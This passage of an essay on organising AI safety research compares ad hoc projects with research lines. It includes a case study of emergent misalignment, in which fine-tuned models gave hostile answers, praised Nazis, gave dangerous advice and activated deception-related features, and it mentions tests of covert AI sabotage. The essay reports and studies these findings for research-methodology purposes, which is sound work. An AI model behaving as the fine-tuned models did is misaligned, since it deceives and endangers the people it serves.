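He also considered methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little, the next few make fast progress and later ones add little. A group big enough to staff both methods fully should do so. If it can't fully staff even one, everyone should work on the better method. A group between these sizes should still split if the two methods have similar prospects.

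Kitcher then showed that selfishness can help spread people across methods. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, crowding lowers each person's odds. Some people therefore switch to the neglected method to improve their chances. But when a method needs a critical mass, one person switching alone gets nowhere, so nobody wants to go first. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once.

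In AI safety, a mentor who starts a research line on a neglected approach, or a programme that assigns several teams to it, could act as the director. A single ad hoc project is more like the lone defector. It may be enough to show that an approach is hopeless, but perhaps not that it works.

The model is less suited to AI safety in other ways. Kitcher assumed that anyone could recognise a correct answer, but there is no agreed test for whether a method has made AI safe. He treated methods as rivals, but developers can use several safety techniques on the same system. He also assumed that people have a rough idea of each method's chances of success, but experienced AI safety researchers disagree widely about them.

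### Ten teams and two approaches

An example with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter. Ten teams can each work on approach A or approach B. With *n* teams, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7^*n*) and B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.7^*n*), independently of each other. The field needs only one approach to work.

If all ten teams choose A, the chance of success is 0.58. If six choose A and four choose B, A's chance is 0.53 and B's is 0.30, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.47 × 0.70), or about 0.67. The last column of the table also assumes that an approach achieves nothing with fewer than three teams.

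| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance of success | Chance if an approach needs three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 62.7% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 66.6% | 66.6% |

Without the minimum, moving even one team to B helps. The tenth team on A adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success, while a single team on B has a 12% chance of succeeding. Any split from five and five to seven and three gives almost the same result. A funder would therefore only need to judge that B is a serious possibility and that A already has plenty of people, without precisely estimating each approach's chances.

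This result depends on diminishing returns and on the assumption that the approaches succeed or fail independently. If B could work only when A does, perhaps because both rely on the same belief about how neural networks store information, the split would give only 53%, and all ten teams should choose A. Dividing teams between approaches with different names may do little to reduce the risk of failure if one discovery could rule out both.

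The three-team minimum makes it hard to switch from A to B, because three teams have to move together. If only one or two move, they make things slightly worse, since they weaken A and achieve nothing on B. If ten teams try ten different approaches, each approach falls below the minimum and the chance of success is zero, however good the approaches are.

A round of unrelated ad hoc projects, each on its mentor's favourite approach, could leave every approach short of the minimum effort it needs to make progress. A research line could get an approach past that minimum with three successive teams, provided the minimum is an amount of accumulated work and each team builds on the last. But if progress requires three teams at the same time, for instance because they need to criticise each other's ideas every week, a line with one team at a time won't be enough.

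The minimum effort an approach needs to produce results favours research lines, and diminishing returns are a reason to spread those lines across more than one approach. Both effects are plausible, but it is hard to say how strong either is in AI safety. A clever experiment may need one team for three months, while a new mathematical theory could need several groups for years.

### How good communication can narrow research

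In Kitcher's story, the chemists know the odds from the start. Researchers usually have to learn them from results, and they can only get results on an approach that somebody is trying. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, by the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2009), uses the history of stomach ulcers to show how this can go wrong. Bacteriologists suggested in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from more than a thousand patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. Most researchers gave up on the idea. But Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it under a different stain in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

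In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods with unknown success rates. In each round, every scientist uses the method they think is better and sees how often it works in 1,000 trials. They then revise their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. If the better method does badly by chance and everyone hears about it, they may all drop it, and then nobody collects the results that would have corrected the mistake.

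Fewer contacts between researchers can help, because one researcher's bad luck then discourages fewer others. In a simple version of the model with ten researchers, one method works 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. The group settles on the better method in about 89% of runs if everyone sees all the results, and in 97% if each researcher hears from only two neighbours. Strong initial opinions have a similar effect, since stubborn researchers keep testing a method after a few disappointing results. But when Zollman combined few contacts with very strong opinions, the simulated scientists failed to agree on the better method. He concluded that diversity is valuable only while a group is still learning which method is better, which is why he calls it transient.

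Later simulations generalise the point. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that habit, garbled communication and sparse networks can all improve a group's eventual solution because they stop people from converging too soon. In *Better than Best*, groups whose members copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own can outperform groups whose members always copy the best one. If that carries over to research, a programme might do better if its trainees choose among several good approaches instead of all choosing the one with the most impressive recent paper.

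There are good reasons not to take this as advice to communicate less. Limiting communication helps most when the methods are almost equally good, which is when choosing the worse one does the least harm. On easier problems, nearly every group finds the better method, and limiting communication mostly wastes time. Some philosophers who searched the medical literature of the period by computer argue that the ulcer story does not show harm from too much communication. In AI safety, keeping results private would also bring back the accidental duplication that coordination is supposed to prevent.

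Research lines can provide some of the benefit without secrecy. A team committed to an approach for several projects will probably not abandon it after one discouraging paper, while mentors who choose a fresh topic every round might all abandon it at once. A written stopping condition limits how long the team persists. Research lines help in this way only if they pursue different approaches. If they all begin with the same one, their persistence makes the crowding last longer. Critics often cite sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting neural networks, as an example.

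### Funders' lists, surveys and shared software

Programmes and funders can also coordinate ad hoc projects directly. Funders can publish the research they want. Open Philanthropy (2025), now called Coefficient Giving, listed 21 areas of technical AI safety. It starred its favourites, such as tests of whether a misaligned AI could sabotage its developers without being caught, and put a dagger beside areas where it would set a high bar. It told applicants considering more than one area to avoid those with a dagger and ideally choose a starred one.

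The list also sets standards for how to do the work. An unlearning project, which aims to make a model forget dangerous information, qualifies only if it tests whether an attacker with full access to the model can recover that information. The recommended test gives the attacker some of the removed facts and checks whether they can recover the rest. Using the same test makes it far easier for teams to compare results, even if they never meet.

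A list is worse at spreading people across areas. Every reader sees the same stars, much as Kitcher's chemists all saw the same odds, and can't tell how many others have already chosen an area. The funder can correct for this because it sees the applications and can turn down the tenth proposal on the same idea. But many trainees never apply to a funder with a project of their own, because their mentor has already chosen one. At that stage the programme can balance approaches, as MATS did when it considered whether another mentor in the same style would unbalance the field.

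The UK's AI Security Institute publishes a research agenda for its Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, many of the areas it covers need teams of three to ten people, and the institute calls for new research groups to take them on. This is the institute's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that real research can have a minimum like the one in the example. A single LASR team has three or four people, so it could meet the lower figure, but it is unclear whether it could make enough progress in thirteen weeks.

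Surveys help people find out what others have done. The third annual "shallow review" of technical AI safety, which Arb Research published in 2025, contains around 800 links. The reviewers went through that year's alignment papers, posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers) and a year of Twitter posts. They group the work by agenda and, for many agendas, explain how it is supposed to help, who works on it (the entry on unlearning names sixteen researchers), who funds it and what critics have said. They also track ideas that didn't work out, which newcomers can otherwise learn about only from someone who was there.

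The reviewers call their survey shallow because they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They leave out policy, misuse and security, rely on public information, and admit that they mostly capture work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. A trainee looking for neglected topics could therefore conclude that nobody is trying an approach that is just hard to write up, or never learn that the approach exists. Because a survey mainly covers finished work, two teams can't use it to find out that they are about to start the same project. They could find this out from a project list like SPAR's, but that list doesn't show what became of last year's projects, so a trainee would learn most from reading both.

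Shared software makes results comparable without any handover. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in new tests of harmful behaviour that use Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating language models. One SPAR project planned to connect its benchmark of how models reason about animal welfare to Inspect so that more people could use it. When an ad hoc project connects its benchmark this way, strangers can run it, but they still won't know which ideas the team tried and dropped. A good handover on a research line would include that information.

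Researchers who use the same software share its faults. Justin Olive and Nelson Gardner-Challis offered a SPAR project to assess the default agent that AI safety researchers use in their tests and to look for better ones that could become the new standard. If the default were weak, many studies would have underestimated what AI models can do. Good tools also make it easier to join an approach that is already popular. Models like Kitcher's, which describe how researchers divide themselves among approaches, normally omit this effect. Philosophers who extended them to fields with several competing standards found that the usual conclusions no longer held reliably.

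### How many approaches?

In 2023 Roman Leventov argued in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (SERI MATS was the programme's name at the time) that trainees needed to learn much more philosophy of science. He complained that a lot of the alignment research on LessWrong, an online forum, "doesn't stack", because people build long arguments on their own intuitions and concepts instead of established scientific theories. If he was right, research lines would only partly solve this, because a team that inherits the last team's notes may still be unable to build on them if the two teams use the central terms differently.

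In the discussion that followed, Leventov said the field should develop perhaps five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, because its resources were limited and he expected it to have little time. He thought three or four sound approaches, used together, would cover most of what matters in human values, and that developers were more likely to adopt approaches that already had momentum. He wanted most effort to go into making those work. For other problems, such as information security and governance, he favored almost as much originality as possible.

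MATS replied that it supports a "diverse portfolio" of research agendas that might prove useful in different scenarios. It denied trying to maximise originality, and said that good research combines broad knowledge, technical depth and serious scrutiny of how researchers know what they claim. Some of its agendas were meant to support one another; for example, research on the insides of neural networks might help people audit AI systems.

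Leventov's case for his number depends more on the view that developers will have to use several approaches at once, and that each must be mature before it is useful, than on a minimum team size. Team size can't justify the number by itself, because a thousand people could form a hundred teams of ten, and twenty teams would be left even if only a fifth of the teams did suitable work. MATS's portfolio, by contrast, makes most sense if any one of its bets might be enough.

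In the ten-team example, one success was enough, and putting all ten teams on A still gave a 58% chance. If the field needs both A and B to work, putting every team on A gives no chance of success, and the best split is five and five, with a chance of about 17%. Each further approach that had to succeed would lower that chance and take teams away from the others. Someone who thinks safety requires several mature techniques together therefore has reason to want a few well-staffed research lines, while someone who thinks a single breakthrough might be enough has more reason to fund a new idea that will probably fail.

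## Whether follow-up work makes findings more reliable

Reliability is about whether findings are true, and a developer can depend on a safety technique only if the findings behind it are true. Depth is separate from reliability. A finding is deep if it explains something, holds beyond the case where someone first saw it, or rules out a theory that people took seriously. "This model lied in 12% of our tests" may be reliable but shallow. A general theory of why models lie could be deep and still be wrong, in which case everyone who builds on it wastes their time.

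Research lines ought to make findings more reliable. A second team usually has to get the first team's experiment running before it can extend it, so it will probably notice if the results differ. It can then try the experiment on another model or test a rival explanation. It also has a reason to correct mistakes, because its own work depends on the result. After an ad hoc project, any checking depends on outside researchers choosing to do it. Repeating someone else's study earns little credit, so they mostly check findings that are already well known.

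The argument assumes that later teams check the earlier result, but they may cite it and build on it without checking. If their project then fails because the result was false, a team of three newcomers with a deadline may well blame their own code.

### How much a repeat adds

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (John Ioannidis, 2005) made famous a standard method for estimating how many positive findings are correct. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that teams test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their experiments have 50% power, meaning that they detect a real effect half the time, so they find 50 of the true hypotheses. The false-positive rate is 5%, so 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also seem to be true. Of the 95 positive findings, 50 are correct, or about 53%.

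Other teams now repeat all 95 studies with more data, which gives them 80% power at the same false-positive rate. They confirm 40 of the 50 correct findings but only about two of the 45 false ones. About 95% of the findings that pass the repeat are true, compared with 19% of those that fail.

This large gain depends on the two studies making their mistakes independently. If a finding was a fluke, a second team probably won't reproduce it. But if the error came from a bug in the code, a quirk of the dataset or an AI judge that labels rambling answers as malicious, a team that reuses the faulty part will tend to get the same wrong result. The table is based on the assumption that these inherited errors pass a repeat 80% of the time, as often as real effects do.

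| Share of false findings due to an inherited error | Share of findings that are true after a successful repeat |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 100% | 53% |

Studies in a research line usually inherit some errors, because the line saves time by reusing code and data. Repeating a study again in the same way hardly helps. If half the false findings come from inherited errors, a second repeat with the same materials raises the share of findings that are true from 68% to 69%, while a repeat by a team that shares none of those errors raises it to 97%.

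If a fully independent team changes the model, data, code and measure all at once and gets a different answer, nobody can tell which change mattered. Researchers working in a structured line can change them one at a time. They might rerun the original experiment, then swap the dataset, then ask someone outside the line to write new code from the published description. An outsider is especially useful for finding assumptions that the original team never wrote down because everyone on it shared them.

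*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes systematic repeats of 100 published psychology studies, with new participants and, where possible, the original materials. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. That figure should not be applied to AI safety, where someone who reruns the same code on the same model will often get nearly the same number, which is closer to checking a calculation than to repeating an experiment. Chance results are therefore less of a worry than choices carried over from the original study. AI safety findings also usually turn out to hold under narrower conditions than their discoverers thought, rather than being simply true or false, as the psychology comparison implies.

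### Emergent misalignment from 2025 to 2026

Research on emergent misalignment is a good example because many teams have worked on it and several have corrected one another. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers each contained an undisclosed security flaw. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.) Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

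The team also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the team suggested that the original model was picking up on the bad intention its training data implied.

Betley and Evans worked at Truthful AI, a small non-profit, and their co-authors were spread over several other institutions, so this was not a typical three-month trainee project. Nobody planned the discovery, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an accident. But it happened during a sequence of projects. Several of the same people had just published a paper on whether models can describe their own habits without being told about them, and some of the models in it had learned to write insecure code. The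 coding tasks came from an earlier project, led by Anthropic, on models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour. A team without this background would have had no reason to ask models that write insecure code about anything but code.

Four months later, two MATS trainees, Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, published a version of the effect that was easier to study, with their mentor Neel Nanda and others. Their *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. (A model organism here is a model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it.) Up to 40% of the new models' answers were misaligned, and over 99% were coherent, compared with 67% for an earlier open model trained on insecure code. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. This work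 ruled out the possibility that the effect was specific to code, needed a large model or was mostly incoherent output, and it gave other researchers models they could experiment on with little compute.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, the same trainees then calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers, and treated it as a direction. Removing that direction reduced misalignment, even in models trained on different data. They concluded that different kinds of bad advice lead models to much the same internal state. In a third paper, they asked why a model learns to be bad in general when it could learn just to give bad medical advice. The three papers share a question, tools and people, so they count as a short research line that began in a training programme.

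OpenAI employees published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) in the same month as the first two of those papers, and they also found the effect. They wrote new insecure and correct answers to the original coding requests, and new datasets of bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a stricter grader but reused 44 of Betley's questions, so their replication was partly independent.

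Wang and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the models were only copying another model's character. Until then, the models had learned from answers that another model wrote under instructions to be wrong. Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Rewarding wrong answers still made it broadly misaligned. In a separate experiment, they compared 2.1 million of the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in misaligned models.

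This follow-up work added a good deal of depth within half a year. Reassuringly, Wang and colleagues also found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

### The corrections

Four of the original authors later found problems with that reassurance and with one of their own conclusions. The Astra Fellowship supported their co-author Jan Dubiński, so a training programme contributed to this step too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models repaired with three popular remedies on questions that resembled the training data. This followed up an unresolved result from 2025, when misaligned answers had risen from 20% to 65% if the question looked like a coding task.

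The first remedy was to mix the insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code. The second remedy, from Wang and colleagues, was further training on harmless examples. After 10,000 examples, the model looked fine on the usual questions but still misbehaved 0.41% of the time in the coding format. That is about ten times the rate without the format, but still low, so the remedy mostly worked.

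The third was inoculation prompting, the technique behind two of the SPAR projects mentioned earlier. It adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour. In one test, models trained on facts matching Hitler's biography gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when given a particular formatting instruction. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in most training runs. But when the inoculating instruction appeared again, almost all the answers gave the name Hitler, and even the opposite instruction led some models to give it.

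Dubiński and colleagues also returned to the comparison model trained to write insecure code for legitimate purposes. The version based on the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class, which they had missed in 2025. With GPT-4o, the model in the original study, the figure was only 0.3%. The first paper was therefore about right on GPT-4o but too optimistic about other models. The researchers were well placed to notice this because they still had the data and knew which result had rested on few tests.

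Outside researchers, Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago, corrected the explanation. They suspected that the models in Soligo and Turner's work were similar because their training data was similar. All three datasets consisted of people asking for advice and getting bad advice. Li and colleagues rewrote training data from one format to another while keeping the content. Misalignment dropped by an average of 52.5% in models trained on the coding format.

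They then compared directions inside the model Olmo, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for medical and financial advice scored 0.77, roughly as the earlier work would predict, but those for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. The earlier finding holds only within a family of similar datasets. Soligo and Turner had checked their result three times, but with data that shared a format. As the worked example shows, such checks provide less evidence than three independent ones.

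Li and colleagues also argue that the persona explanation is too simple. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that had only been told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues had already found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its later answers would be.

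In the same month as the Chicago paper, however, a team in Bonn found support for personas. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and attempts to get round safety rules. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time. Both teams could be right if such features cause the misbehaviour and similarity to the training data determines which questions activate them. It is also unclear whether the same parts of the network are responsible each time, which *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) identifies as a gap in the earlier work on directions.

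*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) offers a less persuasive challenge. Rao and colleagues rebuilt Turner's set-up with risky financial advice and one model, then alternated harmful and harmless training. At first, 40 harmless examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on harmful advice again. But their harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and with answers of similar length, they could make the realigned model misaligned again. This is a useful warning, but they had created the long answers themselves, so it does not establish that Wang and colleagues made the same mistake. They also looked for a sudden turn during training that Turner and colleagues had reported, and saw it the first time they misaligned the model but not in later rounds.

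### The measure almost everyone inherited

Most of these teams reused Betley's method of measuring misalignment, many without changing it. Another language model scores each answer to a few open questions, often the same eight, from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Nobody had designed this method as a standard for the field. Wang and colleagues changed the grader, and Li and colleagues used 822 other questions.

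In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers changed one part of an earlier experiment by putting examples of bad advice in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. Misaligned answers were common when the examples looked like earlier turns in a conversation and rare when the same text looked like documents. The first result relied on a single set of eight examples, so the researchers drew ten new sets for each subject. The difference was still 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 for sports, which makes it very unlikely that the original eight examples were a lucky choice. The repeat can't rule out a fault in the wider pool of examples, because the new sets came from public data made for the earlier model organisms.

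Gupta, Nutter and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) questioned how emergent misalignment is measured in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They trained a model on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences and found that 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Another team had reported about 4% after training on openly harmful code. Either training on harmless oddities can cause emergent misalignment, or the usual questions pick up more than misalignment. A single percentage isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

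In the latest step, three of those researchers supervised a larger test, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and used 3,202 test items to look for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each fine-tuned model, they left out items on the subject it had been trained on, compared it with the model before fine-tuning, and checked whether it had simply become less capable. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model on good answers to the same prompts.

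Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the older measure, the rate on Betley's eight questions, had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change in bad behaviour. This makes it a decent guide to how much a model has changed, but it is much worse at showing which behaviours changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed substantially on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. The insecure-code dataset, which started this research, scored 0.00 on Betley's questions when averaged over Domingues and colleagues' eight models, although it did increase discrimination.

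That zero doesn't refute the original result, which concerned a different model and different training settings. But a team that had started with these models and those eight questions might have concluded that there was nothing to find. The new benchmark also has faults. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and one person did all the human checking of the AI judges. Li and colleagues compared their own judge with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of only 0.60. If judges misread certain kinds of answer, later teams will inherit that problem too.

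### Was it a research line?

The work on emergent misalignment as a whole is too loosely organised to be a single research line. The teams share datasets, test questions and a broad interest in when and why narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. But most of them started from public files and papers, without the failed attempts and half-formed doubts that a good handover includes, and no one seems to have agreed on what would end the work. Betley and Daniel Tan, who worked on both the discovery and *Conditional misalignment*, published a list of open problems, which can suggest projects to outside researchers but can't assign them.

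The work on emergent misalignment does include several short research lines, though. The original researchers kept working on the subject, as did Nanda's trainees. Vetter and Kaczér had both worked on ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training before they studied where it comes from. The researchers in Zürich criticised the measure and then built another one. Arb Research called emergent misalignment "a new agenda" and counted 17 outputs and between 10 and 50 full-time staff by the end of 2025, so the lines grew out of a rush of interest in a startling result.

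The corrections came from both inside and outside those lines. People who had worked on the original study had good reason to examine its comparison model. They found the fault in it and saw that a remedy could hide the problem. Researchers in Chicago found the limits of the shared direction, and researchers in Zürich made the most thorough criticism of the measure. This doesn't mean insiders can't see such problems, but they had used the eight questions for over a year without criticizing them as thoroughly.

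Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can test the competing explanations directly against one another, because each rests on a different combination of code, data, models and training methods. Researchers varied nearly everything except the measure. A planned line of research would probably have tried several measures on the same models at some point, which might have taken one team three months in 2025.

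The case was also unusually favourable to unplanned follow-up, because the result was alarming and easy to explain, the data were public, and a modest computer could reproduce the result once the smaller models existed. Most trainee projects don't attract that many researchers. If one of them contains a false finding, there may be no team like the one in Chicago to discover it, and a planned second project might be the only check it gets.

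### Longer funding and smaller teams

Economists and sociologists have studied, on a far larger scale, how the organisation of research affects its results, though to answer other questions. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biologists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, backs people for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The typical grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, pays for a defined project over three to five years and is harder to renew if the project disappoints.

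Researchers who win a Hughes appointment are already exceptional, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 of them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes group, and measured how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that the appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also published about a third more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work, as one would expect if they took more risks.

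This is some of the best evidence that short deadlines discourage ambitious research. But the weighting can only account for differences the economists could observe, and the Hughes committee may have spotted promise that didn't show up in the candidates' records. The appointment also brings money and prestige, which can raise citations by themselves.

The study doesn't clearly support research lines, because both groups ran permanent laboratories, and a scientist with a series of project grants can pursue one question for decades. The Hughes scientists also used their freedom partly to move into new subjects, which is closer to abandoning a line than to continuing one. And a trainee who has never written a paper may use five years of freedom less well than an established biologist. A more cautious lesson for AI safety is that people do better work when one early failure doesn't end their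 funding, whether or not their next project is on the same question.

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, seems at first to support the other side. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and used later citations to score whether each work replaced what came before or built on it. If *a* later papers cite the work but none of its references, *b* cite both, and *c* cite only the references, the score is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*). It runs from −1, when all of these later papers cite the work alongside its references, to 1, when they all cite the work without its references.

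Small teams scored higher on this measure, with papers falling by about 70 percentiles as teams grew from one author to fifty. Much of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers on similar topics or by the same person in teams of different sizes. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular work, while small ones drew on older and less-known ideas. But people weren't assigned to teams at random, and some problems may need more people because they are already well developed. The score also has a weakness, since a paper whose references are missing from the database automatically gets a 1.

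Ad hoc projects mostly have small teams, but so do the projects on a research line. Four successive teams of three would appear in such data as four small teams, even if they shared all their code. The score is also biased against a successful line, because someone who uses the fourth team's result will often cite the first team's paper too, and each such citation lowers the fourth paper's score. Neither study measured whether the findings were true, so if a line's third project showed that its first was wrong, this would not count in the line's favor in either study.

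## How each form can produce shallow output

Shallow output is work that researchers can publish or present but that changes little about what anyone should believe or do, even if its findings replicate. Ad hoc projects and structured research lines can both produce it, for different reasons.

### Shallow, wrong, small and failed work

*We are in the era of Science Slop*, an online essay, describes a physics paper that followed an AI's suggestion to use an established formalism to work out when non-linear theories violate relativity. The paper is a clear case of shallow work because, although the mathematics was correct, the resulting criteria had nothing to do with the problem, and physicists had settled the matter decades ago. The essayist has no reason to think the paper is wrong but calls it "unnecessary".

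A result can be wrong without being shallow. Palmer's 1954 study of ulcers reached a false conclusion that led most researchers to abandon the correct explanation.

Small results are often useful. For example, researchers drew ten new sets of bad-advice examples to check whether their original eight had been a lucky choice. The check added no new idea, but it removed one reason to doubt the finding.

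A failure is informative if the method could have succeeded. Suppose a team searches a model's internal activity for signs of sabotage and finds none. If the same search detects sabotage that the team planted as a test, other teams learn something about where not to look. If the team never planted any, its method may be weak, and other teams learn very little from the result.

When a project ends, it is hard to judge whether its output is shallow. For example, the coding tasks that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment came from a project on hidden triggers, and nobody on that project could have known the tasks would lead to it.

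### Deadlines and cheap variations

A team with thirteen weeks has to choose a question that it can answer, write up and present in that time. It can measure how often a model lies in its test, but finding out why the model lies might take a month or three years, so a prudent team avoids that question. The deadline also gives the team a reason to stop at the first presentable graph, when another month of work might have shown that the graph has a mundane explanation.

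In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a MATS mentor wrote that a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session seemed to have prioritised fairly shallow investigations. The mentor granted that deep work is hard to finish in three months, but said few projects even seemed to be heading that way. The mentor blamed incentives, because trainees' careers benefit most from work that others can easily see and judge, even when their mentors would like them to spend the time thinking. For the next cohort, the mentor chose people who would be happy to think for the whole period without feeling much pressure to produce anything. The mentor had spent a 2017 internship that way and came away with some blog posts and, perhaps, a habit of thinking more deeply. Impressions from a quick look at some posters are weak evidence, and the mentor hadn't yet seen how the new cohort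 would turn out. But a newcomer in the same discussion had also noticed the problem. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a very specific hypothesis, and hardly any had room for a person who wanted to think, write and be challenged until a thesis emerged.

On a research line, shallow work is more likely to come from easy variations on earlier studies. The second team inherits the tasks, the code and practically the outline of the paper, so it can swap in another model, dataset or metric and have new results within weeks. The first swap may be very valuable because it shows whether the finding holds elsewhere, but by the tenth, readers can usually predict the result.

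Medical research offers a partial parallel. A team at the University of Surrey examined papers that used one large American health survey to propose links between health conditions and lifestyle. The number of these studies had grown rapidly, according to Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research ‘weakening quality of science’* (2025), and the team warned of a flood of low-quality papers. The parallel is only partial because many separate groups used the survey as a template, with no handover between them. A popular public dataset can therefore also lead ad hoc teams to produce low-effort variations.

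Some invented numbers can illustrate when a variation is worth doing. Suppose that a new question takes twelve weeks and has a 30% chance of producing a useful result, meaning one that should change what someone does. A variation takes three weeks, and the first has a 20% chance, with the chance halving for each later one. In twelve weeks, a team could do four variations and expect 0.375 useful results, compared with 0.3 from the new question, but the first two variations account for 0.3 of that total. The third adds only 0.05, less than the 0.075 expected from three weeks of work on the new question, so the team should do two variations and then move on. If its funder counts papers, the team has an incentive to keep doing variations, because each one yields a paper in a quarter of the time.

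Giving teams twice as long could distinguish the two mechanisms. If deadlines were to blame, a team would still write one paper but use the extra time to add a missing control or test a rival explanation. If easy variations were to blame, it would write two similar papers. The MATS extension offers a rough version of this experiment. Outside researchers could blindly score papers that the same fellows wrote in the first phase and in the extension. The comparison would be imperfect because fellows with promising projects may be more likely to get an extension, and fellows also gain experience as they go.

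### Searching under the streetlight

The best-known complaint about shallow work in AI safety is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which he calls a postmortem. He opens with the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers similarly work on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He mostly takes this as given, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and tries to explain how it happened.

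His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers who join a programme like MATS or AI Safety Camp. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, even if someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Funders can see whether Bob has results much more easily than whether his results matter, so over time the field fills up with people like him, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest.

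Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, his third character, starts on Alice's problem and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve it without relying on accurate sensors. She sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by saying that the easier version is useful progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard version. Usually she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful.

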